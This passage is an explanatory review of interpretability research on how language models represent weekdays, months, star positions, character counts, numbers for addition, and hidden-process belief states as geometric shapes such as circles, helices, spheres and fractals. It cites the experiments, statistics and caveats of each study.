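Real data rarely meets such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the number of bits of information one coordinate gives about the other, at the rotation where that number is smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of the data that fits into a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

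For weekdays, the scores depart from the strict definition, under which seven isolated points are a mixture because a line through Monday's point contains a seventh of the data. The scores also can't be used to tell whether the points form a circle. With exact coordinates, seven evenly spaced points on a circle have a separability index of 1.95 bits, while seven points scattered at random in a plane would score higher, at about 2.5 bits.

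### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues searched for these features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that rebuilt a circle from two axes would have to use both axes for almost every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the autoencoder should instead learn many directions around the circle and use only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions would then have high cosine similarity, so the researchers grouped the learned directions by this measure, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and plotted the results with PCA.

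In layer 7 of the smallest GPT-2, one group had the days of the week in order around a circle. Two other groups had circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first component measured how strongly the whole group was active. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone.

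Engels and colleagues first picked out these circles by eye. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a combination of the two scores, the three circles came 9th, 28th and 15th. The scores therefore help narrow the search, but few of the other groups had an interpretable shape. The researchers don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Replacing one day with another

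To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give.

The intervention changed the hidden state at the day's token. Suppose the prompt says Monday and the researchers want the model to act as if it said Friday. They first fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to the point

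(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

where a is the number of the day. They then moved the hidden state to Friday's ideal point on this circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts.

In the early layers, this intervention pushed the model toward the answer for Friday almost as strongly as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a Friday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token. A plane taken from the sparse autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer's score was on average 2.01 higher than the old one's with this plane, compared with 2.58 higher with the plane fitted to the prompts.

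The experiment shows that the circle's two coordinates are enough to determine which day the model uses when an average replaces everything else that distinguishes the prompts. The average still contains what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the token is a weekday. The experiment doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because other directions may also encode the day in an undisturbed run. The researchers used the average partly to remove the effect of such backups.

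Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but the comparison was unequal. The five-component replacement left the rest of the hidden state in place, possibly with the original day still in it. A better control would keep the averaging and use another plane in which the seven days are distinct but out of order. If that plane worked equally well, the model would not depend on the circle's calendar order.

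### The model adds ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding numbers, rather than by rotating the starting day by the right number of steps, as a circle would suggest. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The circle is present at the token "August". But the model combines the two numbers at the last token, in the feed-forward block of layer 18, and the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. They copied a small part of the hidden state between prompts. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to write 14. It sometimes wrote 114, which they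 also counted as a success, and the overall success rate was above 60 percent. The copied part also differed between sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so the model had not yet reduced the sum modulo 12.

Only 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation, and the model uses the same ones for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. Disabling them cut its accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent.

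This is compatible with the patching result, because later layers can get the prompt's month or day from the circle and then convert it into a number. But it weakens Engels and colleagues' broader claim that circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so Mistral 7B may still work differently.

### Why word statistics produce a circle

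If the model doesn't need a circle to add, the circle may come from its training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from the same matrix M that Nava and Wyart used for trees. M measures how much more often than chance two words occur near each other. The paper's main assumption is translation symmetry, which for weekdays would mean that the entry in M for two days depends only on how far apart they are, so Monday relates to Tuesday as Thursday does to Friday.

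Each row of M is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines. To check this, suppose the entries of M are 1 for a day with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring days, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. The table multiplies Monday's row by a cosine that completes one cycle per week.

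| Day | M with Monday | Cosine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday | 0.6 | 0.623 | 0.374 |
| Wednesday | 0.3 | −0.223 | −0.067 |
| Thursday | 0.1 | −0.901 | −0.090 |
| Friday | 0.1 | −0.901 | −0.090 |
| Saturday | 0.3 | −0.223 | −0.067 |
| Sunday | 0.6 | 0.623 | 0.374 |

The products add up to 1.434, which is 1.434 times Monday's cosine of 1. Tuesday's row gives 0.894, which is 1.434 times 0.623, and the other rows work the same way. The seven cosines therefore form an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.434, and so do the corresponding sines. Plotting each day's cosine against its sine puts the seven days on a circle in calendar order.

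The constant pattern has an eigenvalue of 3, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The waves with two and three cycles per week have eigenvalues of 0.317 and 0.248. The slowest pair of waves, with one cycle per week, therefore holds 72 percent of the remaining variance, which is why a PCA plot shows a circle. This pair comes first because M falls with distance. If M were highest for days three apart and lowest for neighbours, the leading circle would put days three apart next to each other.

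Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months, years and US states, but not on weekdays. In English Wikipedia, M for two months depends mostly on the gap between them and falls roughly exponentially as the gap grows. Word embeddings trained on these statistics formed the predicted circle of months, and so did hidden states in Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with the theory is largely visual. The theory correctly predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their overall scale.

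The departures from the predicted shapes make sense too. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, its displacement faded when the prompt made clear that it meant the month. The years form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence with two ends, but the curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they aren't interchangeable with other years.

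The circle doesn't depend on the months appearing together. When the researchers set M to zero for every pair of months, word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed them on a circle in the right order, because other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The proofs cover only word embeddings, so, as with the trees, a match in Gemma doesn't establish that co-occurrence is the cause there.

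### A circle made of separate features

The same statistics can also produce a circle without any feature that represents an angle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues propose that each month has its own one-dimensional feature, which indicates only whether the word is present. The directions of these twelve features form a circle because the model has to fit them into a limited number of dimensions.

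Prieto and colleagues point out that interference between features in superposition, usually treated as noise, can help when the features tend to occur together, because seeing "December" is evidence for "Christmas". They trained an autoencoder to record which of 10,000 words appear in a passage, using only 1,000 numbers. The directions for the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had found a simpler version of this, in which models with too few dimensions merge correlated features into their principal component.

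On this account, the circle should disappear if the autoencoder has enough dimensions. In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations ran around a circle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it made them perpendicular. The months in the text experiment also became nearly perpendicular as the autoencoder grew.

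A different kind of circle or map appears when a network has to calculate with a number. Prieto and colleagues call this value coding, as opposed to presence coding. They trained a small network to output the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so the data contained no useful correlations between cities. The network still arranged the cities like a map, because its task required coordinates. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

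The patching experiment can't show whether later layers use the weekdays as angles or as seven separate directions. If the weekdays are unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle, Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most about 0.62 with any other day's. A later layer can therefore detect Monday from the dot product, without using its position as an angle.

Training a series of wider and wider language models on the same text would be more informative. As width increases, the directions for the days should become perpendicular if the circle is presence-coded, while a value-coded circle should remain. Another option is to edit the training text so that "Monday" occurs mostly with "Thursday". Under presence coding, the order around the circle should change. If the model uses the angle for calendar arithmetic, the days should stay in calendar order.

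The existing evidence leans toward presence coding for weekdays. GPT-2 has the circle but can't do the arithmetic, and Llama 3.1 8B does the arithmetic without rotating the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) also finds that the days act more like seven separate states than parts of a continuous ring. However, Prieto and colleagues worked with small autoencoders and toy networks, and they leave separating the two kinds of code in real language models to future research.

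### A sphere for the night sky

A circle and the curve that models use for character counts are both one-dimensional, since one number gives a position on either. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) asked whether hidden states place stars and constellations on a two-dimensional surface, the sphere on which they appear from Earth.

They tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters on 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each object into 25 prompts like "the closest constellation to X is". At each layer, they took the hidden state of the last token and used linear regression to predict the object's position from the eight leading principal components. They always fitted the regression without the object whose position it was predicting.

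In six of the seven models, the best layers explained 65 to 85 percent of the variance in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The regression used only eight components to fit 187 objects, so it had little chance to memorize positions.

The hidden states might instead contain a flat chart whose axes are the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude. Two stars on the sky's equator at longitudes of 5 and 355 degrees are 10 degrees apart in the sky, but they lie at opposite edges of such a chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distance between each pair of hidden states as a weighted sum of squared differences in the coordinates of the sphere and the chart. They set latitude aside because it is almost identical in both. The sphere's other coordinates had clear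 positive weights, while the chart's longitude had a weight of zero or less. This rules out a flat chart in the eight leading components.

A three-dimensional map would also include each star's distance from Earth, but the distance of a star's hidden state from the centre of the sphere had no consistent relationship with the star's real distance. A hidden state's distance from the centre depended more on the type of object, with constellations lying further out than stars.

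The prompts may explain part of the result. At the last token, the model is about to name a neighbour, so objects with similar answers should have similar hidden states. If similarity falls with distance across the sky, the three coordinates of the sphere become the leading patterns, just as sines and cosines do for a circle. With more general prompts, such as "X was first observed by", the sphere almost vanished from the eight leading components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open how much of the spherical structure comes from words that occur together in text.

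The researchers also don't establish what the models use the sphere for, since they only read the hidden states and didn't change them. When they asked the reasoning models directly for coordinates, the answers were within 1 degree for most of the stars and other non-constellation objects, much more accurate than the sphere would suggest. This was also true of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model and the only one of the seven that shows little sign of the sphere, so a model can locate stars accurately without having this sphere among its leading components.

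## Counting characters on a curve

The star study found a sphere in the hidden states but didn't show what the models do with it. For a simpler quantity, the number of characters since the last line break, researchers have traced most of the steps from input to output. Many of the texts that language models train on, such as source code, emails and court rulings, have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict the next line break, a model has to compute how full the current line is. But its input is a sequence of tokens that doesn't specify how many characters each token contains.

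In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published online in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. If the text is about element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

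The model also has to infer the line width from the earlier lines. The researchers tested this by rewrapping ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

### A count in six dimensions

A linear probe on an early layer predicted the count from a single direction in the hidden states with an R² of 0.985, or a typical error of 4 or 5 characters over this range of widths. But the count also affects the hidden states in other directions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95 percent of the variance, and the averages traced a curve resembling a helix in the first three components.

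The researchers trained a classifier to choose among all 150 counts, and it was typically off by 5 characters. So the extra dimensions don't make the count noticeably easier to read, and the case for the curve depends on how the model uses it.

To test this, they removed the curve's dimensions from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also tried removing random directions, but this is a weak control because a few random directions out of thousands carry almost no information about any particular quantity. The model's predictions of other tokens are a better control, since general damage would have made those worse too.

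They also changed the count in the aluminum example. In three early layers, at the last two tokens, they subtracted the average hidden state for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Why the curve ripples

Neighbouring counts have similar vectors. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity drops below zero and then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and show that it follows from fitting many points into few dimensions.

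With 150 dimensions available, each count could be similar to its nearest neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. To simplify the mathematics, suppose the counts form a closed circle, so that 150 is next to 1. The table of similarities is then circulant, like the one for weekdays, and its eigenvectors are waves. Each wave needs two dimensions, one for its cosine and one for its sine, while the constant pattern needs one. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant and the waves that complete one and two cycles. If the desired peak is very narrow, all the waves have nearly equal weight, and two counts that are d apart have the similarity

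s(d) = (1 + 2 cos x + 2 cos 2x)/5, with x = 2πd/150

| Distance between counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

A narrow peak is a sum of many waves that reinforce each other at distance zero and cancel elsewhere. Without the faster waves, the cancellation is incomplete, and what remains oscillates. More dimensions make the peak narrower. The similarity first reaches zero at a distance of 30 with five dimensions and at about 21 with seven.

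All the vectors in this construction have the same length, so the counts differ only in direction. That suits a transformer, because normalization would erase differences in length. If the counts lay along a single ray from the origin, normalization would make them indistinguishable.

Real counts don't form a closed circle, and the peaks in Haiku widen as the count grows. Even so, waves of this kind explained at most 10 percent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as possible. Subtracting the average doesn't fully explain the ringing. In a random walk, it makes distant points negatively similar, but the similarity doesn't become positive again further out.

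Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. So ripples can form without any special property of text, though word statistics can also produce waves, as they do for the months.

### Turning one curve against another

Increasing every count by 8 rotates the points in each wave's plane by a fixed angle, so a single matrix can move every point 8 counts along the curve. An attention head can do this with its query and key matrices.

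Haiku stores the width of each earlier line on a similar curve, at the token for the line break. Suppose both curves were circles that completed one turn every 150 characters. A count of 42 would then be at 100.8 degrees and a width of 50 at 120 degrees. An attention head that rotates the counts by 19.2 degrees aligns the two, so its attention score is highest when 8 characters remain. The same rotation aligns a count of 72 with a width of 80. If each quantity lay on a single ray instead, the score would be proportional to count times width, which grows with both numbers and so can't peak at a particular gap between them.

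Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way and call them boundary heads. Before the rotation, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After applying one head's query and key matrices, the cosine is close to 1, and the best match is a width slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

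A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space, because its output may be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads, each with a different rotation. Their summed outputs form a curve in two dimensions on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Removing these two dimensions also had a large effect only on line breaks. Changing the position along the curve altered the model's prediction in the aluminum example.

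The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. About 90 percent of the way through the layers, the two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The subspaces don't have to be perpendicular for this, since a linear readout can subtract quantities stored along any two independent directions. On real text, the boundary had a 91 percent chance of ranking a position that needed a line break above one that didn't.

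This comparison seems to involve only the most likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that the model shifts probability to the line break from every word too long to fit, though in principle it could. They also leave open how it handles words of several tokens and how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### Building the curve from straight pieces

Attention heads in the first two layers produce most of the count, contributing about four times as much as the feed-forward blocks. Each head in the first layer makes a rough estimate. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends to the last line break, and its output points toward counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens, and its output points toward a count of about 40, adjusted down if those tokens are short and up if they are long.

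Other heads make the same switch at different points in the line. Each head's output lies almost on a straight ray, but the sum of the outputs bends as one head after another switches. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The researchers then looked for text that would disrupt this mechanism. They noticed that some of the heads that attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", a delimiter in git diffs, which list changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line drew part of these heads' attention to the string and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

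They also tried 180 different two-character strings. Most changed the line break's original probability of 0.79 only moderately, so a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few strings with a large effect mostly looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads generally changed the prediction more.

This supports the proposed mechanism without editing hidden states. However, strings that look like code might also make the model expect a different kind of text, in which lines break for other reasons. Preventing the heads from attending to the inserted string would distinguish between the two explanations. If the heads are responsible, the model should predict a line break again.

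### The same curve in open models

Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Haiku. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The four original sizes of GPT-2 predicted 12 to 20 percent of the line breaks correctly, while Pythia 410M, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64 percent. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, and T-Tech suspects the training data. Probes recovered the character count with an R² of at most 0.36 in GPT-2 and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B.

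Llama's averages, plotted on their first two principal components, made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. T-Tech found this by fitting a straight line to the angle, with an R² of 0.98. But a random walk of 150 steps would also seem to rotate steadily, with a fitted period of about 184 steps and the same R², so this single turn is weak evidence for a helix.

Interventions provide better evidence. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the three leading components from layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's line-break errors increased sharply, while removing three random dimensions had no effect.

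They also trained a LoRA, a small addition to the model's weights, to bring the model's curve closer to an ideal helix. This training never scored the model's output. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. But when they copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other changes made in training.

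The original model made its largest errors when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, which suggests that its estimate of the line width was often uncertain. A more precise character count would not fix this. The training also used the true count at every token, so some of the benefit may come from that information rather than from the helical shape.

### Many features for one curve

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features before they found the curve. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers. Each feature responds to its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two or three are active at once. Together, the features cover the curve. As the count grows, one feature's coefficient falls while the next one's rises, so the reconstruction moves almost straight from one feature's direction to the next.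 The reconstruction follows the real curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

Dictionaries of three sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the tiling doesn't depend on one dictionary. However, some features split further by line width, and the researchers had selected the ten features because they responded smoothly to the count.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined the question more broadly in April 2026. They distinguish three outcomes:

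- In capture, a small fixed group of directions reconstructs the whole curve, with about as many directions as the curve's flat subspace has dimensions.
- In shattering, each direction covers its own stretch of the curve and few overlap.
- In dilution, many overlapping directions cover the curve redundantly.

Capture may require slightly more directions than the subspace has dimensions, because the coefficients can't be negative. For example, two directions with nonnegative coefficients cover only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs three.

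The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoder captured these shapes best when it could use about four directions at a time. With fewer directions, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, reconstruction kept improving as more features were used, well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies. They conclude that these autoencoders dilute the shapes. Some year features responded to a particular last digit and others to a particular decade, so an analyst who looked at one feature at a time could easily miss the sequence of years.

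The features therefore have to be grouped afterwards. Engels and colleagues had grouped them by the similarity of their directions, but features for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It assigns a pattern of active (s = 1) and inactive (s = −1) features the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

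where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The numbers h account for how often each feature is active. A positive J means that two features tend to be active together, and a negative J means that they tend to exclude each other, as features for different parts of a curve would. Strong values of either sign can therefore reveal a group.

This method and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the features for colours, days and temperatures better than the similarity of their directions did, though the comparison used only three features per concept. The method also found an unexpected group of features related to measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. The researchers regard grouping features this way as an unreliable workaround until autoencoders can learn curves directly.

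### A helix for addition

Researchers have proposed a similar curve for the numbers that a model adds. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of whole numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They approximate the hidden state at the number a by a learned matrix C applied to the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

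The first entry increases steadily and the others go around circles, so a single period would give an ordinary helix. Four periods sharing one straight axis give a "generalized helix", the paper's term. The position on the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix approximation for *a*. They measured how much this raised the score of the answer that would be correct if *a* were the first number, and compared this with other replacements. The table gives the largest rise at any layer.

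| Task | Full hidden state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

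For addition, the helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the full hidden state. The circles alone recover 82 percent, so the straight axis that makes the shape a helix adds little. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no relevant effect, so the helix's success isn't just due to its flexibility. But PCA does better on three of the other tasks, so the hidden states must contain useful information that the helix misses.

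Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating the circles, like the hands of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into the answer. The model could answer 80 percent of the prompts with about 1 percent of the neurons. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted periodic functions, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

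They couldn't isolate the rotation itself. Adding two angles requires products, as in cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, and they didn't find where the model computes them. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. The evidence that the models represent numbers on circles is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add them with the clock algorithm.

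*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a different account, in which models combine many simple rules. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a first number in a particular range. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them can raise the score of the correct number.

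Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Disabling the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and had a smaller effect on other sums. On average, more rules applied to wrong answers than to correct ones, but the neurons' total support for the right number was slightly lower. This suggests that the model fails because its rules are imprecise rather than missing.

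The two accounts overlap. A neuron that detects even numbers has a period of 2, and one that detects a last digit has a period of 10, so both could take their input from the circles. The rules describe how these neurons respond to the input that the helix describes. The accounts disagree about whether the responses amount to a general method of adding angles, and neither set of experiments settles that.

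Todd and colleagues tested the circles in Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month comes four months after June, which the model answers by adding ordinary numbers. The original model got 36.3 percent right with offsets of up to 95 months. Training it only to sharpen the circles for the two numbers raised its accuracy to 73.3 percent, slightly above the 71.9 percent from training on the answers. But copying the sharpened circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3 percent. They recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most. Much of what the training improved therefore lies outside the circles.

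## Belief states: a geometry derived from theory before it was measured

Researchers found most of the shapes described so far by plotting hidden states, and explained them afterward. When a model's training sequences come from a known random process, they can derive the shape before training the model. They calculate what an ideal predictor has to keep track of, which gives a definite shape, and then look for that shape in the model's hidden states.

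### What an ideal observer believes

A hidden Markov process has a few hidden internal states. At each step, it moves at random to a new state or stays where it is, and emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Much of this work uses the Mess3 process, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. In one version, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter for the resulting state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

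An observer who knows these rules but sees only the tokens can't be sure of the current state. The best they can do is assign each state a probability and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every token. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and it contains all the information in past tokens that helps predict future ones.

Before any token, the belief is one third for each state, and after an A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next token is B. We first allow for a possible move. The probability that the process is now in state 1 is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the probability for each of the other two states is 0.11375. We then multiply each number by the probability that the state emits a B, which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Finally, we divide these by their sum to get the new belief.

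| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

### A fractal in a triangle

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller one inside it. Token A maps the corners to (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and (0.37, 0.03, 0.59), so after an A, state 1 has a probability of at least 37 percent whatever came before. The same holds for B and state 2, and for C and state 3.

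After the first token, the belief can therefore never return to the centre of the triangle, where each state has a probability of 33 percent. The possible beliefs fill at most three smaller, slightly overlapping triangles around a central hole. Each later token shrinks the whole pattern, including its holes, into all three triangles. Repeating this forever produces holes at ever smaller scales, which makes the set of possible beliefs a fractal.

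### The fractal in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer only to predict the next token in sequences from this version of Mess3. The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens. It never saw the hidden states of the process.

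The researchers then ran every possible input through the model and used linear regression to predict the ideal belief from the final layer. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by about 2 percentage points. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the error fell along with the model's prediction loss.

A fit to only 20 percent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 percent. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to other inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. Overfitting was not a serious risk, because the fit had only 65 adjustable numbers per probability and there are almost 89,000 possible inputs.

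Mess3 is a weak test in another respect, though, because the belief can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. The probability that the next token is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for the other letters and their corresponding states. A well-trained model has to produce these probabilities, and its final layer contains their logarithms in linear form, so it must contain at least a slightly distorted copy of the fractal.

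### The same prediction from different beliefs

To separate beliefs from next-token predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits followed by a bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that the first random bit has just appeared. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 regardless of the first bit's value, but the observer's belief has to include that value because the third bit depends on it. A model that kept only its next-token prediction would lose that information.

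This process has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states. No single layer of the transformer represented the belief states well, but a linear fit to all the layers together did. Distances between the fitted belief states matched distances between the ideal ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The model therefore keeps information that is useful only for predicting later tokens, and the final layer can drop some of it because that layer only has to produce the next token.

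The combined fit deserves more caution than the one for Mess3. It used about 256 numbers per input, and by our count there are fewer than 1,300 possible inputs of up to ten tokens. The paper reports the 20 percent test only for Mess3. However, the error fell as the model improved, which wouldn't happen if the fit succeeded only because it used so many numbers.

The theory determines which pasts a perfect predictor must distinguish, but it doesn't require the hidden states to arrange them in the shape of the beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without a linear copy of the belief geometry. The linear copy in trained models is therefore an empirical finding that doesn't follow from good prediction alone. They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model performs Bayesian updates. A linear fit shows that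 the beliefs can be read out linearly from the hidden states, but the model could compute its predictions in some other way.

### How attention builds the shape

The ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, whereas attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what attention can do under this constraint and compares the result with one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3.

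Their answer starts from one third for each state and adds a separate correction for every past token, equal to the change that would be right if that token were the only one seen. If the process moves to each other state with probability x, the correction from a token n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, or 0.85ⁿ in the example above. In the trained models, the attention weights decayed at this rate and hardly depended on which tokens appeared. The vectors that attention added for A, B and C pointed toward the three corners of a triangle.

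These sums also form a fractal, but not the same one as the beliefs. A fractal alone is therefore not evidence of Bayesian reasoning, since adding up the fading effects of recent tokens also produces one. In the example, a single A raises the probability of state 1 from 33 to 85 percent. Adding the two corrections for AA would raise it to 129 percent, but the correct value is 97 percent. The feed-forward block bends the intermediate shape into nearly the right one, though Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for this step. Their formula for the intermediate shape works best when each state emits its own letter 20 to 60 percent of the time.

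The theory also predicts when a model needs more than one attention head. If x is greater than one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so the influence of a token alternates in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern. As predicted, models with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. In models with two heads, one head handled the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the predicted shape returned.

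### Several hidden processes at once

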